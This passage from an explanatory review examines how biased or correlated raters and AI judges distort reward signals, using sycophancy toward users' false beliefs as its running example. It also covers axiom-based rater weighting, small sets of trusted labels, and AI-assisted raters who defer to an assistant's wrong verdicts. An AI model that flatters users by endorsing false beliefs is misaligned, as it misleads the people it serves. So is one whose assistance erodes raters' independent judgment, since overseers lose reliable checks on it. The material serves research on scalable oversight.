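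independent votes. The average correlation on the main dataset was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 2.2. However many judges with this correlation a developer adds, the total stays below 1/0.391, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges would almost never be unanimously wrong. By a rougher estimate, ten human labels were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones.

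Better ways of combining the votes hardly helped. Methods that gave stable results closed at most 11% of the gap in accuracy between the panel and independent judges, even when they could use correct answers to set the weights.

One of these methods, Dawid–Skene, estimates each rater's reliability from how well their labels match the consensus it infers. If most raters are swayed in the same direction, it gives more weight to the raters who are swayed most and less to those who resist.

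### Weighting raters by fixed axioms

Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning*, propose to judge raters against fixed rules instead of against one another. They call these rules *axioms*, and their examples include safety constraints and logical facts. Their method, *Epistemic Source Alignment*, starts by trusting all raters equally. At a small, random share of steps it looks up the value z that the axiom assigns to the system's action and updates the weight of each rater:

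new weight ∝ old weight × exp(−η × |rating − z|)

The number η sets how fast trust changes. Training then uses the weighted average of the ratings as its reward.

The method's guarantee requires every truthful rater to come closer to the axiom than every biased rater, by an average margin of at least γ. The total weight of the biased raters after t checks is then at most

(number of biased raters / number of truthful raters) × exp(−ηγt)

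With eight biased raters, two truthful ones, η = 0.5 and γ = 1, the biased raters' combined weight falls below 1% after 12 checks. A larger biased majority adds only a few more checks.

Another theorem covers raters who adapt their bias to keep their influence. If the axiom's value equals the true reward on average, with a typical error of σ, any rater with a bias above 2σ loses influence, but one with a smaller bias may not. In the running example, raters' liking for agreement adds 1.466 to the agreeing answer's score. If we treat that as a bias in a rating, the theorem no longer guarantees that these raters lose influence once σ exceeds 0.73.

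In simulations, 80% of the raters were biased. One task was a grid with a distant goal, a patch of lava and a worthless "candy" tile that the biased raters praised. Training on the mean or the median rating led the agent to the candy, while the axiom-based agent learned to ignore the biased raters. In a second task, biased raters penalised a simulated robot for moving, but the axiom-based agent learned to hop roughly as well as one trained on the true reward. A third task varied the share of biased raters. Dawid–Skene did well at 20% and failed at 60%, whereas the axiom-based method succeeded at both. Every method failed when all the raters were biased.

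The axioms must be right. If an axiom shares the raters' bias, the method shifts trust toward the biased raters just as quickly. In the robot task, the list of settings gives the true reward as the axiom, although another appendix describes a simpler check for forward movement. If the list is accurate, the experiment shows only that the method can identify reliable raters when it is given the true reward. Ghasemi and Crowley name the reliance on hand-designed axioms as their main limitation.

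The checks must also cover the cases where the raters' feedback is wrong. On the grid, the axiom covered only the lava, and it exposed the biased raters because they also understated the lava's danger. If they had been honest about the lava and lied only about the candy, they would have passed every check. Raters who mark arithmetic correctly but reward flattery would likewise pass an arithmetic test.

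For sycophancy, the failure when 100% of raters are biased may matter most. The simulations divide raters into honest and biased, but nearly everyone may like being agreed with to some degree. If every rater switches 40% of their choices, no weighting of those raters can recover the true preference.

### What trusted labels buy

A developer can settle the direction of a preference with very few trusted labels. Suppose experts with enough time prefer the correction 80% of the time. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, limits the chance that the majority of n such labels is wrong to

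exp(−2n × (0.8 − 0.5)²) = exp(−0.18n)

This bound falls below 5% at n = 17. It is cautious, since a majority of 17 labels has a 99.7% chance of being right, and a majority of seven already has a 97% chance. If the developer cannot pick out false-belief prompts in advance, getting 17 labels on them takes about 170 labels in total, because only a tenth of a random sample are false-belief prompts. A developer who suspects a hundred different kinds of prompt needs 43 labels on each to have a 95% chance of getting every direction right, assuming preferences as clear as this one.

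*Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025) derives the same kind of bound, in which the number of labels grows in inverse proportion to the share of affected prompts. It also claims that a developer who knows which prompts are affected needs only ordinary ratings on them, but this doesn't follow when there are two possible answers, A and B. The paper considers two possible worlds, one where A is better and raters tend to choose the better answer, and one where B is better and they tend to choose the worse one. Raters favour A equally often in both, so the developer needs trusted labels to tell the worlds apart.

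Seventeen trusted labels would have almost no effect if the developer added them to thousands of swayed ones. They are more useful for deciding which kind of answer to favour, for example by setting the size of an agreement penalty. A preference estimated from 17 labels is typically off by about 10 percentage points, but at β = 5 that does little harm. If the developer aimed for a 70% preference instead of 80%, the policy would agree with the false belief in 0.6% of prompts.

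*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) studies learning when only a share of the data is reliable and the rest can be anything. If that share is half or less, the bad data can imitate good data with a different answer, and no method can distinguish the two. But a learner can often narrow the possibilities to a short list, then use a handful of verified points to pick the right one. Charikar and colleagues note that untrusted data cannot reduce the number of verified points needed unless we assume something about it.

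Meister and Valiant (2017), in *A Data Prism*, apply the idea to crowds. If each rater judges ten random items and the good raters make no mistakes, a fixed number of verified items is enough even if only slightly more than one rater in 1,024 is good. However, the proof requires more raters than the tenth power of the number of items, which means more than 10³⁰ raters for 1,000 items. A good rater must also be right more than half the time, so raters who choose the correction only 48% of the time do not qualify. Zeng and Shen (2021), in *Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd*, reduce the number of labels needed to a manageable level for simple threshold rules, even when most raters are adversarial. Their method also needs some raters who are usually right.

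Kohli cites a proof by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt that if an AI judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no method of removing the judge's bias can cut the number of trusted labels needed by more than half.

### Many cheap labels or a few good ones

Trusted labels are expensive, so developers have to decide how many to buy. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, tested this with questions that have known answers. A good label cost one notional dollar, and a cheap one, from a small language model, cost ten cents. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model first on the cheap labels and then on the good ones:

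| Budget | Cheap labels in the best mix | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| $65 | 100% | 70% |
| $257 | 90% | 77% |
| $1,025 | 30% | 82% |
| $4,097 | 0% | 87% |

In the $257 mix, slightly more than half of the money went to good labels. Larger models needed fewer examples. On a general-knowledge test, GPT-4o-mini reached about 92% accuracy with so few good labels that adding cheap ones did not help.

The cheap labels helped because most of them were right, so they moved the model in the right direction before the good labels refined it. Labels from swayed raters would first move it in the wrong direction. In the running example, buying cheap labels on false-belief prompts could therefore be worse than buying none, even at a budget where Mallen and Belrose would spend everything on them.

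Later work on preference data also favours quality. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that adding 12 million unchecked comparisons to a small starting set barely improved its reward model, while adding checked comparisons improved it steadily. *Labels or Preferences?* (2026) formalises the choice as a budgeting problem in which each item can get either a preference or, for a higher price, both a preference and a true label. Developers need items with both to measure errors in each direction.

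### Helping raters see more

Developers can also try to improve the ordinary labels by giving raters an AI assistant, which is suited to errors raters make because they see only part of the situation. But *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, warns that a rater who gets a persuasive explanation along with the answer may always defer to the assistant.

Jain and colleagues tested which parts of an assistant's output help raters. They focused on 280 sentences that the assistant was unsure about and judged correctly only about 60% of the time. Raters without help were right 69.3% of the time, and those who saw only search results and quoted evidence were right 73.3%. When the assistant's verdict was wrong, the evidence did not lower raters' accuracy, which was 64.0% with it and 61.5% without help.

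Raters who also saw the assistant's reasoning and verdict did much better when the assistant was right and significantly worse when it was wrong, so there was no clear overall gain. Showing them two opposing arguments prevented this over-reliance but did not improve accuracy either.

When raters are nearly evenly split, a small shift in preference changes the trained policy a lot, so a gain of four points could matter a great deal. But evidence may have little effect on raters who know the belief is false and reward agreement out of kindness.

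A larger trial shows how an assistant can take away what makes human raters useful. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items, including deceptive answers and unsafe plans by AI agents. The majority vote of three unaided people was right 62.5% of the time and an AI judge 65.3%, but they often erred on different items. A perfect choice between the two on each item would have been right 78.0% of the time.

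In one form of assistance, raters saw up to three candidate answers with reasons, in random order. In the other, an AI system split the task into parts and filled in those it was confident about. Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 61.7% and 64.5%. But on items that the AI judge got wrong, accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% with the first form and from 36.2% to 21.8% with the second. On detailed unsafe plans, it fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with the first form and 84.9% with the second. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons are observational, so other differences between the groups may have contributed.

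If assistance did cause the drop, it made partly independent raters copy the AI judge, which makes a vote between them less useful. Leaving raters unassisted and choosing between their answers and the judge's did not solve the problem either. Across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and type of help, even the best selection rule for each combination scored an average of 0.3 points below the better of the two sources.

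Critiques of critiques have had modest success. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025), an AI model answered 46.1% of a set of maths questions correctly. People who critiqued its answers reached 53.1%, and people who critiqued the AI's own critiques reached 56.3%. On a language test with a larger model, critiquing the AI's critiques also took less time than answering from scratch, 15 minutes compared with 22.

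The value of an aid can also change as raters gain experience. When Jain and colleagues later returned to the same pool of raters, accuracy without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set of sentences. On the sentences the assistant found hard, showing raters evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing them the assistant's reasoning, verdict and confidence now made them less accurate than having no help.
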